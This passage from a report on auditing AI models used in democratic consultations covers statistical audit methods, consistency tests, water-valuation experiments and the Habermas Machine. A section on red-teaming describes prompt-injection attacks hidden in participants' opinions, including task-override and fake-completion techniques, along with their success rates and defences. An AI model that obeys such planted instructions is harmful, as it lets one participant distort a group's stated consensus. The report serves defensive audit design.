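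When money is short, it makes sense to spend more of it on the questions where the model is weakest. But as *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out, the auditor doesn't know which questions those are before anyone has answered. A small pilot on every proposal would give some indication.

The auditor must also fix n beforehand. An auditor who checks the results after every hundred answers, and stops as soon as the model seems to fail, will reject a good model more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the auditor stop at any point.

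In their method, language models judge every item and people judge a random sample, chosen so that items are more likely to be included if human answers to them are hard to predict. The calculation gives more weight to answers that had a low chance of selection, so the uneven sampling doesn't bias the result. The method then tests each possible value of the true average with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value as the human answers arrive. If the gambler's money reaches 20 units, the method rules the value out. When the value is correct, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. The probability that the audit never rules out the true value is therefore at least 95%, the same confidence level as in the formula above.

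Gao and colleagues tried this on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. They estimated that a DeepSeek model chose the same reply as a person about 62% of the time. An interval 10 percentage points wide required about 870 human answers, and one 7 points wide required about 1,970. The ordinary sample-size formula gives 739 for the narrower interval.

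Being able to stop at any time thus requires more than twice as many answers, even with help from the language models. When Gao and colleagues fixed the stopping point in a test on simulated data, their method reached a width of 0.07 with about 500 human answers, whereas the ordinary formula would require 784. For a single consultation with a deadline, a fixed sample needs fewer answers. The flexible method suits a model that stays in use for months, or an audit whose critics might suspect the auditor of choosing a convenient moment to stop.

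The method can work with inaccurate language models, but it assumes that the population stays the same and that the human answers contain no errors. Both assumptions are doubtful in a consultation, because discussion is supposed to change people's minds and answers may be as unstable as those Jenke and King recorded.

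## Consistency and perturbation tests that need no new human answers

A 5-point margin of error requires nearly 400 human answers per group, which is a lot to ask of an organiser who hasn't decided whether to use a model. Perturbation tests let an auditor rule out some models before collecting any answers.

Rewording the chatbot proposal, listing the answer options in another order or switching to a newer version of the same model should not change the predicted votes. Reversing a participant's written opinion should move her predicted vote in a known direction. The auditor doesn't need to know how far it should move, or how she would have voted.

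### Deciding what should not matter

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared the predictions of 18 language models with real answers to 30 policy questions from a large 2021 American survey. They also changed the order in which the prompt listed the facts about each respondent, without changing the facts or the wording. Reordering alone could move the estimate of national opinion by double digits, more than the average error of Verasight's best system.

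This is a clean test because survey respondents never see the prompt, so the order of the facts in it can't affect a real answer. The order of the answer options is harder to judge because it affects people too, so a model that predicts answers to a particular questionnaire perhaps ought to shift a little when the options move. Shor and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Tjuatja and others that dealt with this by using two sets of edits, one known to sway people and one that people generally ignore, such as typing errors. The predictions of a good model of stated wishes should change with the first set but not the second. An organiser who wants considered interests would prefer a model whose predictions changed with neither, so the auditor has to know which of the two the model is meant to predict before choosing the edits.

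Correcting for an order effect can also remove much of what looked like a model's opinions. In a 2023 study that Shor and colleagues cite, language models tended to choose whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers randomised the order to cancel this out, the models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options.

Two precautions apply to all these tests. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the auditor should run the unedited prompt several times and count only the changes that exceed this background variation. Someone should also read the paraphrases, because a reworded proposal can easily end up a little stronger or weaker than the original. (Edits that someone designs to exploit the model belong to red-teaming.)

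### Flip rate and result-change rate

The flip rate is the share of predicted approvals and disapprovals that change under an irrelevant edit. The result-change rate is the share of such edits that change the chosen slate. The result-change rate can be high even when the flip rate is very low.

Suppose a model predicts how 100 participants would vote on five statements, and the organiser puts the two most popular statements on the slate. The auditor then rewords the prompt.

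| Statement | Predicted approvals before | Predicted approvals after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 |
| B | 51 | 49 |
| C | 49 | 50 |
| D | 30 | 30 |
| E | 20 | 20 |

Two people's predicted votes on B changed from approval to disapproval, and one person's predicted vote on C changed from disapproval to approval. These 3 flips in 500 predictions give a flip rate of 0.6%, but they changed the slate from A and B to A and C. Another edit might flip 40 predicted votes on A, 20 in each direction, which would leave the slate the same despite a flip rate of 8%.

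If the auditor tries 20 harmless edits and the slate changes after six of them, the result-change rate is 30%. An organiser should care more about this figure than about the flip rate, but it depends partly on how close the options were. B and C were almost tied, and a different 100 real people might well have reversed them. The honest course is to publish the near-tie, since even a perfectly stable model would give the organiser no good reason to prefer B.

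Rules with thresholds are especially sensitive to flips. If a statement needs 40% support in every group, two flips among 1,000 predicted votes can make it fail by reducing approvals in group B from 81 to 79 out of 200. An auditor should therefore report flips separately for each group, along with their direction.

### Simulated groups that don't add up

An auditor can also check whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, did this for a content moderation task. Fact-checkers can't examine every doubtful claim that circulates online, so a platform might use simulated opinions to decide which claims different groups would find harmful. They collected 160 claims on subjects including abortion, immigration and sport, and tested nine models: three versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1,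 GPT-5-mini, LLaMA 3, Mistral Large and Amazon's Titan. Several are now old, and none is among today's strongest.

The prompts had the model answer as a man or as a woman and rate, from 1 to 6, how likely a claim was to harm some demographic groups more than others. Four more prompts, listed in an earlier version of the paper (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025), were meant to produce the view of the whole population. One gave no perspective, and the others specified "a neutral perspective", the view of "a neutral person" and the view of "an average person".

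The first check is logical consistency. If simulated men rate a claim at 2 on average and simulated women rate it at 4, the average for everyone must lie between 2 and 4. A model that puts it at 5 has contradicted itself. The share of men in the population that the three figures imply is

q = (overall average − women's average) / (men's average − women's average)

which here gives (5 − 4) / (2 − 4), or −0.5. No population is minus 50% men.

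The weak form of the test requires q to lie between 0 and 1 for a set proportion of the claims on a topic. The strong form requires a single value of q to fit all of them. If one claim implies that 50% of the population are men and another implies 10%, both values are possible, but the claims fail the strong form because they can't describe the same population.

The researchers reported results for 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and the four population prompts. Only 12 passed the weak test when it required consistency on 80% of claims, and only two passed when it required 90%. In 19 of the 96, some fixed mix of men and women was plausible. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model tested, did not do markedly better than the rest.

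More combinations passed the strong test than the weak one. This can happen because the two tests use different statistics, and a pass means only that the data didn't rule the hypothesis out. On some prompts, Titan's answers were compatible with every mix from all women to all men, which is little evidence of a coherent population.

Some of the failures may also be less serious than they look. An impartial judge's view need not fall between those of men and women, so a prompt for a neutral view isn't clearly a prompt for an average. Models that predict little disagreement are also the most likely to fail. A model that predicts 4.0 for men, 4.1 for women and 4.3 for the population fails, although the three figures are close together. A model that predicted 1 for every man and 6 for every woman would pass whatever it predicted for the population. Auditors should therefore report the size of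 each miss as well as the number.

### When expectations stand in for data

For the second check, Neumann and colleagues compared the gap between simulated women's and men's ratings with the gap that people who know the subject would expect. Men and women should disagree about how harmful claims on abortion are, but not about how harmful obvious truths and falsehoods are, such as "A circle is round". The table shows how much higher the simulated women's ratings were, in points on the six-point scale.

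| Model | Obvious claims | Abortion claims | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, June 2023 | 0.45 | 3.42 | False gap |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, November 2023 | 0.36 | 2.05 | False gap |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, January 2024 | 0.72 | 2.37 | False gap |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.07 | Missing gap |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.43 | False gap |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.11 | −0.10 | Both |
| LLaMA 3 | −0.29 | 0.13 | False gap |
| Mistral Large | 0.03 | 0.53 | Missing gap |
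| Titan | 0.33 | 0.61 | False gap |

No model met both expectations, and some errors were bizarre. According to the earlier version of the paper, Titan rated the claim that all diseases can spread through radio waves at 1 when answering as a man and at 6 when answering as a woman.

A model passes if its gap is statistically significant and in the correct direction, even if the size is far off. On abortion, LLaMA 3 passes with a gap of 0.13, while Mistral's gap of 0.53 counts as missing because it was not significant. In the researchers' own survey, women rated the abortion claims 1.75 points higher than men did, so LLaMA 3 was much further off than Mistral. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo also passed, with a gap almost twice the survey's. The survey is a weak benchmark, however, because only 27 people supplied its ratings.

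The team also tried training the models on some of the human ratings and putting rated examples in the prompt. Both methods generally brought the gaps closer to expectations but didn't improve logical consistency much. No combination of model and method passed the whole assessment.

### A water-quality survey put to six models

Expectations can come from theory as well as common sense. Economists often ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner river. Because they can't compare the answers with real purchases, they check whether the answers change as economic theory predicts, which they call theoretical validity. They also check whether different ways of measuring the same value agree, which they call convergent validity. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied these ideas to language models.

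The researchers used a survey published by Vossler and colleagues in 2023, in which American households voted on whether to pay an annual tax for five years to improve water quality. The nine scenarios combined three kinds of improvement with three places: the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, and a region about 25 times larger that included the home. Six models each voted ten times on every combination of scenario, tax level (ten levels from $20 to $3,000) and household income (three levels), giving 16,200 votes in all. The researchers defined willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes were yes.

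The most basic prediction is that support falls as the price rises. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round votes, including those at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price for the distant watershed but approved almost any tax for the household's own watershed. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved as theory predicts throughout. Their yes votes fell to 0% and 8%, respectively, at the top price.

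The next tests concerned the size of the benefit. A policy that includes everything in another policy, and more, should be worth at least as much. The models broke this rule only once, possibly by chance. They also valued the distant watershed below the home watershed in all 33 comparisons that the researchers could score. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the larger region below the home watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. In one, Sonnet 4.5 valued the whole region at $919 and the home watershed at $1,620.

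Willingness to pay should also rise with income, and it never fell in 69 comparisons. The $3,000 ceiling weakens this result, because many estimates at the highest income had already reached it and could not rise further. With the same caveat, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every theoretical test that could be scored.

They did much worse on convergent validity. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times the human figures, and Terra's about six times. Their valuations also rose at least in proportion to income, while people's usually rise much more slowly.

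The older models' answers depended heavily on the format. When the researchers asked for the maximum acceptable tax instead of a vote, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted for a $3,000 tax every time in the referendum. Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high, and GPT-4o's 2.3 times as high, when the models could reason before naming a figure.

The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and the researchers haven't yet tested the reverse order. They acknowledge that a bias towards one option could have made the weakest models approve nearly every price, and they plan to run the swap.

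### Consistent and wrong

The table shows the average value, in dollars a year, placed on a one-level improvement in water quality on the survey's six-level scale. The models' averages are for an income of $75,000.

| Place | People surveyed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home watershed | 316 | 1,155 | 1,623 |
| Distant watershed | 165 | 462 | 925 |
| Whole region | 300 | 1,463 | 2,066 |

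Both models put the three places in the order theory requires, but both would also support a $1,000 tax for an improvement to the home watershed that was worth about $316 to the average household. Tests of direction can't detect this error, because multiplying every valuation by four leaves the direction of every difference unchanged. Alexander and Kling add that a model could pass because it applies a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, or because its training text included the economists' own papers on these tests.

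The prompt asked the models to advise a household, not to predict its vote, and an adviser may have good reasons to value clean water more than the client does. But a fourfold overestimate is an error in a model meant to predict preferences.

In the human column, people valued the whole region slightly less than their own watershed, the same mistake that counted against Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The difference is within sampling error, and the comparison is rough because home watersheds vary in size. But if people do answer this way, a perfect prediction of their answers would fail the test. The digital twins in the mega-study made fewer errors of judgement than the people they represented, so they might pass such tests more easily than those people would. Tests from economic theory are therefore better suited to checking predictions of people's considered interests than predictions of their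 stated wishes.

Stability is even easier to achieve without accuracy. A model that predicts 65% support in group B whatever the prompt contains has a flip rate of zero. An auditor could detect this by reversing the participants' written opinions and checking whether the prediction stays at 65%. But a model that moved from 65% to 50% would pass this test even if the true figure were 40%.

Failing a consistency test is more informative than passing one. In the 2025 version of their paper, Neumann and colleagues found that models with false gender gaps on the obvious claims also tended to exaggerate gender gaps on other topics, when compared with human ratings. A test that needs no new human answers therefore gave some warning of errors that would otherwise take human ratings to find. The evidence comes from only seven models, three of them versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it is suggestive at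 best.

### Drift after updates

An update can also change the opinions a model simulates. Across those three versions, the same prompts produced a gap between women and men on abortion claims of 3.42 points in June 2023, 2.05 in November and 2.37 the following January.

The 2025 version of the paper tested this drift and found that updates could change one simulated group's ratings but not another's. On claims about LGBTQ issues, the ratings of simulated men rose after the first update and fell after the second, while those of simulated women stayed stable. An organiser comparing the groups over time would have seen their disagreement shrink and then grow, even though nobody had changed their mind. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo gave different answers to 27% of multiple-choice opinion questions.

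GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date, but auditors still have difficulty knowing which version of a model they are testing. Alexander and Kling could access Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra only under undated names. They collected some of their votes a week apart, so they can't be sure the same version answered both times.

To detect drift, an auditor can keep a fixed set of inputs, run it again after every update, and calculate the flip rate between the old predictions and the new. The auditor should also rerun the set whenever they learn that the developer has changed the prompt. A large shift means that the earlier audit no longer describes the model in use. It doesn't prove that the model has become worse, because an update may correct an old bias, and the auditor needs new human answers to determine whether it has improved. An audit report should at least state the exact version tested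 and the date.

### Models that rate summaries in place of people

Perturbation tests are harder to apply to summaries than to votes. When a language model summarises the same opinions twice, the wording nearly always differs, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters. These tests are supposed to avoid the expense of asking people, so some researchers train a second model to make that judgement.

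*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes one such model, DeliberationJudge. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions, including tariffs, tipping and the effect of AI on people's lives, and had five language models write 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained DeliberationJudge, a small language model, on 80% of these ratings and tested it on the rest.

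DeliberationJudge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. It took about 0.03 seconds per rating, while most of the other models took more than eight seconds. The comparison slightly favors DeliberationJudge because the general-purpose models were given no examples. With five rated examples in the prompt, GPT-5 reached 0.37 on representation, compared with 0.47 for DeliberationJudge.

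The researchers then repeated the exercise with two new questions, on phones in schools and on flexible working.

| Quality rated | Correlation on the original ten questions | Correlation on the two new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Informativeness | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Neutrality | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Approval for policy use | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The design of the first test probably explains part of the drop. Six people rated each summary, and the team split the ratings at random between training and test, so almost every test summary had also appeared in training with other people's ratings. DeliberationJudge could do fairly well by learning which summaries people liked. Training a larger model, GPT-4.1, on the same ratings didn't solve the problem. It scored between roughly zero and 0.16 on the new questions.

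These limits affect the study's other findings, which rely on DeliberationJudge's scores. It gave lower representation scores to people who considered their opinion a minority one, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the question on tariffs, and to people whose opinions were unusual by a statistical measure. Randomly chosen groups showed a difference of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size can't explain the result. The summaries may well neglect minority views, as the researchers conclude, but DeliberationJudge may also rate unusual opinions less accurately because its training data contained few of them. Human ratings from the same minorities would help to separate these explanations.

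The same caution applies to the team's check for order effects. An opinion's position in the list given to the summarising model made no consistent difference to how well the summary represented it. This is reassuring given the large order effects that Shor and colleagues found, although the tasks differ. The scores again came from DeliberationJudge, so the check would miss any difference that people would notice but those scores don't reflect.

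Most proposals in a consultation about AI rules will be new to any model that predicts stakeholder preferences. Before relying on such a model, an auditor should have some participants rate summaries from that consultation and compare their ratings with the model's. Running the model twice is no substitute, because DeliberationJudge will give a summary about school phones the same score every time, even if that score doesn't match what people think of the summary.

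## Red-teaming models that write consensus statements

A participant who wants a consultation's summary to favour her side can submit an instruction to the model instead of an opinion. The model may follow it, because it receives the organiser's instructions and the participants' opinions as one stretch of text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An organiser can keep outsiders away from the model's weights and training data, but can't stop participants from sending it text, since the consultation exists to collect it.

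*Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on two language models. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, extended the test to seven. The researchers built none of these models, so the work is closer to a third-party audit than most of the evidence so far. But they tested general-purpose models in a reconstruction, and no consultation was using the results.

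### One hostile submission per group

The opinions came from a 2023 experiment in which small groups in the UK discussed public policy. For the main test, Gudiño-Rosero used 62 questions that people could answer with yes, no or "not sure", each with three to six written opinions. A model wrote a consensus statement from the real opinions, then wrote another after he replaced one of them with a hostile text. A small language model trained to classify texts labelled each statement as for the proposal, against it or ambiguous.

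He decided which label was correct by applying a majority rule to the opinions. The statement should support the proposal if more than half of the group agrees, or if exactly half agrees and fewer than half disagree. The same rule, with agreement and disagreement swapped, determines when it should oppose the proposal. Otherwise the statement should be ambiguous. He discarded every case in which the model had broken this rule before any attack, which left 35,521 pairs of statements. The misalignment rate is the share of pairs in which the label changed.

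The hostile texts argued for or against the proposal and used one of two techniques. Some told the model to drop its task and take on another. Others imitated a finished answer, so that the model would treat the original task as complete, and then gave it a new task. The texts also varied in rhetoric, using direct commands, claims that agreement was impossible, emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements, or invented statistics.

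### Which statements changed

The table shows how often an attack moved a statement to the attacker's side, across all seven models.

| Statement without the attack | Attack for the proposal | Attack against the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| On the opposite side | 58% | 35.3% |

Ambiguous statements were more vulnerable than clear ones in every model. Gudiño-Rosero's explanation is that a finely balanced group gives the model only a weak majority to reflect. This is plausible, and worrying, because organisers most need a reliable summary when a question is close. But his "ambiguous" category also includes groups in which most people were unsure, while a group split three to two counts as clear. An ambiguous statement is also only one step from the attacker's side, compared with two for an opposing statement. An auditor could separate these explanations by sorting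 the results by the actual vote margin.

The thesis found attacks in favour of a proposal more effective, whereas the 2025 version, which tested only LLaMA 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 Nano, had found the models more vulnerable to attacks against one. Hostile text that opposed the proposal and imitated a finished answer changed 46.3% of LLaMA's statements and 34.0% of GPT-4.1 Nano's. With the simpler technique, the figures were 28.7% and 24.6%. The more dangerous direction therefore seems to depend on the model and the technique, so an auditor has to test both directions.

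These overall rates also understate the danger to the losing side, because they include statements that already agreed with the attacker. Among LLaMA statements that initially supported the proposal, the same attack turned 64.2% against it.

In the thesis, direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible did the most damage. Emotional appeals, false experts and false statistics did less, so the models seem to have followed instructions more than they responded to persuasion. The success of claims that agreement was impossible should concern organisers, because a participant who is happy with things as they are can keep them that way by making the group look deadlocked, without winning the argument.

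The models' vulnerability also varied with the politics of the attack. Gudiño-Rosero had GPT-4.1 Mini read the 2024 manifestos of 15 British and Northern Irish parties and record which proposals each supported. In nearly all the models, attacks that suited right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, changed more statements than attacks that suited left-wing parties favouring independence, such as the Scottish National Party. This does not prove a conservative lean, because the manifesto labels are unreliable. They list the Conservatives as opposing free health care for all citizens but supporting government payment for health care and education. Parties also take positions on different questions, so the gap may come from the questions. An auditor should test matching texts for and against the same proposal.

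### What the defences changed

Gudiño-Rosero added three defences to LLaMA 3.1 8B, one after another. A second language model first replaced any hostile texts it found with a note that an opinion had been deleted. Software then reduced each remaining opinion to a label (for, against or ambiguous) and a few bullet points. Finally, he trained LLaMA to list the participants' positions, count them and apply the majority rule before writing the statement.

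| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and reduced opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, reduced opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the hostile texts, yet failures fell by only about ten points, so hostile text reaching the model can't explain most of the remaining failures. With a defence in place, the thesis judges each statement against the majority of the remaining participants, and LLaMA was bad at following majorities even when nobody attacked it. The training probably helped so much because it taught the model to count. Giving an untrained model a calculator to count with cut the failure rate to 29.6%, while training aimed only at resisting hostile text left it at 46% to 47%.

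Even when there was no attack, the full set of defences changed the label of about 15% of statements. Deleting a submission can also change the correct answer. If a group is split three to two and the detector deletes one of the three, the remaining group is tied. Losing a vote may be a fair penalty for an attacker, but an honest participant flagged by mistake would lose hers too.

The detector flagged none of the genuine opinions in this test, but it may make more mistakes in consultations about AI, because its instructions forbid participants to mention AI or to say how the AI should behave. If a participant answers the organiser's question by writing that a chatbot should forget conversations after a month, the detector could flag her answer as an attack. An auditor should run the detector on honest opinions from the consultation itself and count how many it deletes.

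Results on one model also poorly predict results on another. In the 2025 version, a different kind of training cut LLaMA's failure rate under the most effective attack from 46.3% to 19.4%. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the rates across the four types of attack ranged from 24.6% to 34.0% before training and from 26.2% to 28.3% after. Since the lowest rate rose, the training must have made at least one type of attack more successful.

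### From an attack to an audit measure

An auditor first needs to know what the statement is supposed to do. Gudiño-Rosero's majority rule is easy to check, but an organiser looking for common ground might want a statement that both sides can accept, and a statement that reflected the views of only three people out of five would fail that test. The organiser should commit to a rule before the audit starts and give that rule to the model.

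Interpreting the attack results requires knowing how often statements fail without an attack. By the thesis's rule, 63.1% of LLaMA's ordinary statements failed, as did 56.2% of those from the Habermas Machine, the system built for the UK experiment. Neither was designed to follow that rule, so these figures don't show that they were bad at their original task. Out of 100 LLaMA statements, about 63 would break the rule without an attack. If the 57.9% rate applied to the other 37, an attack would change about 21 of them, and only 16 would follow the rule both with and without an attack.

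People should also label a sample of the consensus statements to check the sorting model's labels. The model matched GPT-4o's labels on 98% of 600 opinions, but that test compared it with another language model, and it used participants' opinions, which tend to be blunter than consensus statements.

The auditor can then measure how many failures an attack adds. Suppose that in 200 discussions, 160 statements follow the rule and 40 break it. Under attack, 30 of the 160 break the rule and 8 of the 40 happen to follow it, so failures rise from 40 (20%) to 62 (31%). But if a second run without an attack also breaks the rule in 12 of the 160 cases, chance could explain 12 of those 30 failures. The report should give all of these numbers, because a single rate would hide either the model's ordinary unreliability or the effect of the attack.

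The last quantity is the number of participants an attacker must control. Gudiño and colleagues always had the attacker control one. Because one person is a large share of a group of three to six, they repeated the test with written statements by Swiss parliamentary candidates, combining 5 to 40 at a time. The attacks changed between 19.9% and 26.0% of the results, and single attacks still worked in groups of more than 30.

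Auditors can measure an attacker's influence by the number of honest participants who would have the same effect. If 25 people support a proposal and 15 oppose it, opponents would need 11 more people to become the majority. An attacker who reverses the statement with one submission therefore has the influence of 11 people.

Someone could also fake the 11 opponents. Ruhr-Uni-Bochum's *AI "swarms" could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy* reports a warning in *Science* that fleets of AI-driven personas could infiltrate groups and make it look as if the public agreed. If each persona submitted an ordinary opinion, a detector of hostile instructions would miss them, and even a model that counted opinions perfectly would include them. Only checks on participants' identity would help. An auditor should therefore report separately how many hostile instructions and how many ordinary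 fake opinions it takes to change the result.

### Exaggeration by real participants

A real participant can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. She might call a proposal intolerable when she only mildly dislikes it, or leave out the part of her opinion that helps the other side. People do this in ordinary politics, and an organiser can hardly ban it. A model should ignore a planted instruction, but it should take an exaggerated opinion into account because it can't measure how strongly she really feels.

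The Toulouse experiments don't measure the effect of exaggeration on its own, because even the emotional appeals and false endorsements told the model what to put in its statement. To isolate that effect, an auditor could write three versions of the same submission: a sincere opinion, an exaggerated one, and one with a hostile instruction. If the exaggerated version changes the result nearly as often as the instruction does, a detector for hostile instructions offers little protection.

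Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, studied a milder form of strategy mathematically. In their model, two people each have an AI representative, and the group's decision is the average of what the two representatives say. Each person decides how much to reveal. The representative's expected estimate of that person's preference is

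λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where θ is the person's true preference, μ is what the AI assumes about people in general, and λ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the amount revealed. Revealing more takes effort, and revealing everything is infinitely costly, so nobody does it.

People who differ from the AI's assumption in opposite directions reveal more than people who differ in the same direction, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away. People on the same side can leave the effort to each other. For example, suppose the AI assumes a preference of 0, but Alice prefers 3 and Bob prefers 1. With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, Alice reveals enough for λ to reach about 0.81, and Bob reveals nothing. Her representative says 2.44 and his says 0, so the decision is 1.22. This is much closer to Bob's preference than the decision of 2 that they would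 have reached by taking part directly.

Nobody lies in this model, but Alice would have two reasons to exaggerate her preference. Her representative understates it, so she could exaggerate just to be represented accurately. The decision is also an average, so even with perfect representatives, she could claim a preference of 5 and move the decision from 2 to 3, her true preference.

These results come from a simplified setting with two people and one scale, and Chen and colleagues didn't test them on human participants. They still point to a gap in held-out comparisons. People who answer an auditor's questions with nothing at stake have little reason to withhold or exaggerate, so a model could predict their answers well but do worse in a consultation whose outcome matters to them.

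### No voting rule is completely safe

Most voting rules cannot give an organiser a system in which nobody gains by misreporting an opinion, because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. As Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) state it in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, the theorem covers every deterministic rule for choosing among at least three options, provided that each option can win and no single voter always decides. Under any such rule, some voter can get a better result in at least one situation by submitting a false ballot.

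The majority rule in the thesis is an example. Two people in a group of four support a proposal, one opposes it and one is unsure. Exactly half agree and fewer than half disagree, so the statement should support the proposal. If the unsure participant would prefer a neutral statement, she can pretend to oppose the proposal. The group is then tied, and a model that followed the rule perfectly would write an ambiguous statement, which is what she wanted.

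An audit that failed every system with such a case would fail nearly all of them, including elections run by hand. But the theorem doesn't establish how often these cases arise or how easily a voter could recognise one. It also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where nobody has a reason to lie in a simple majority vote. The theorem is no excuse for a model that obeys planted instructions, because it is about false ballots, and an instruction written on a ballot wouldn't affect a correct count.

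Some rules are also harder to manipulate than others. In the earlier example with seven voters and three options, each first place earned two points and each second place earned one, and b beat a by nine points to eight. If two of the four voters who prefer a move b from second place to last, b drops to seven points and a wins. If the winner is instead the option with the most first places, a wins when everyone votes sincerely, and the three voters who prefer b to a can't change that however they vote.

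Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose measuring the share of small elections in which a voter could gain by lying. For each election, a computer tries every ballot that one voter could submit and records whether any of them gets that voter a better result than an honest one. The researchers then ask how often a language model acting as the voter finds such a lie, since an opportunity nobody can find is less of a threat. An auditor can use the exhaustive search on votes and rankings, but can only sample written opinions because there are too many possible submissions to try them all.

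### From statements to predicted votes

Gudiño and colleagues attacked models that write statements, and their failure rates don't carry over to models that predict individual ratings, which they didn't attack. For predictive models, the danger depends on where the attacker puts the instruction. If a model predicts each participant's votes separately, an instruction hidden in one person's opinion should affect only that person's predicted votes. But the text of a proposed statement goes into the prompt for everyone whose vote the model predicts. An instruction hidden there could raise the statement's predicted support across the whole consultation, so an auditor should test proposed statements first.

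Even if 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit doesn't apply to kinds of attack the auditor didn't try. The thesis covers only texts that a person could read and understand, and leaves out the strings of apparent nonsense that software can generate to confuse a model. Its seven models are also small, chosen partly because they are cheap to run, and larger models may behave differently.

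Publishing the attacks lets others repeat the test, but it also helps attackers. The thesis prints its hostile texts in full and warns that attackers will study any published detector and learn to evade it. An auditor could publish only the types of attack and their success rates, and give the developer the exact texts except for some kept for the next audit. The withheld texts would serve the same purpose as held-out responses, because a developer who has seen every attack can train the model to resist only those.

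## The Habermas Machine: what access to data and model an auditor needs

The opinions in Gudiño-Rosero's experiments came from work on the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements meant to win the agreement of a divided group. A preference-predicting model determines which statements the group reads. The researchers published the answers of thousands of participants, but their list of released materials doesn't include that model. Outsiders can therefore check much more about the participants than about the model's predictions.

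### How predictions choose the statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants, usually in groups of five, each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model with 70 billion weights then drafts 16 candidate statements from all the opinions together.

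A second, much smaller model, called the reward model, takes the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate, and produces a score for how much that participant is likely to agree. If candidates A and B score s_A and s_B for the same person, the predicted probability that she prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The researchers trained this model on earlier participants' rankings.

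Sorting the scores gives a predicted ranking of the 16 candidates for each participant. The system treats these rankings as ballots in a simulated election and counts them by the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats every other one wins. If there is none, because X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest victory. In the earlier example with seven voters, a beats both b and c by four votes to three, so it would win, although b won on points. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates.

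The winner becomes one option for the participants. The system repeats the process until it has four options, according to *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer. Participants rank the four, and the system picks one by applying the same counting method to their real rankings. Participants then write criticisms of it, the system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and they rank those. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

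In the first round, people vote on only four of the 64 statements. The reward model's predictions eliminate the other 60 before anyone reads them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also contrasts the Habermas Machine, which infers people's preferences, with systems that ask for them directly.

### What the 2024 study measured

The study involved 5,734 people in the UK. For its main comparison, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediator wrote a statement for the group and earned a bonus if the others preferred it. They preferred the Habermas Machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

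The mediators had instructions but weren't professionals, and this comparison had no round of criticism. The system's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, although people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

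In other experiments, groups that used the system moved closer to agreement. The share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set of sessions. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions didn't converge.

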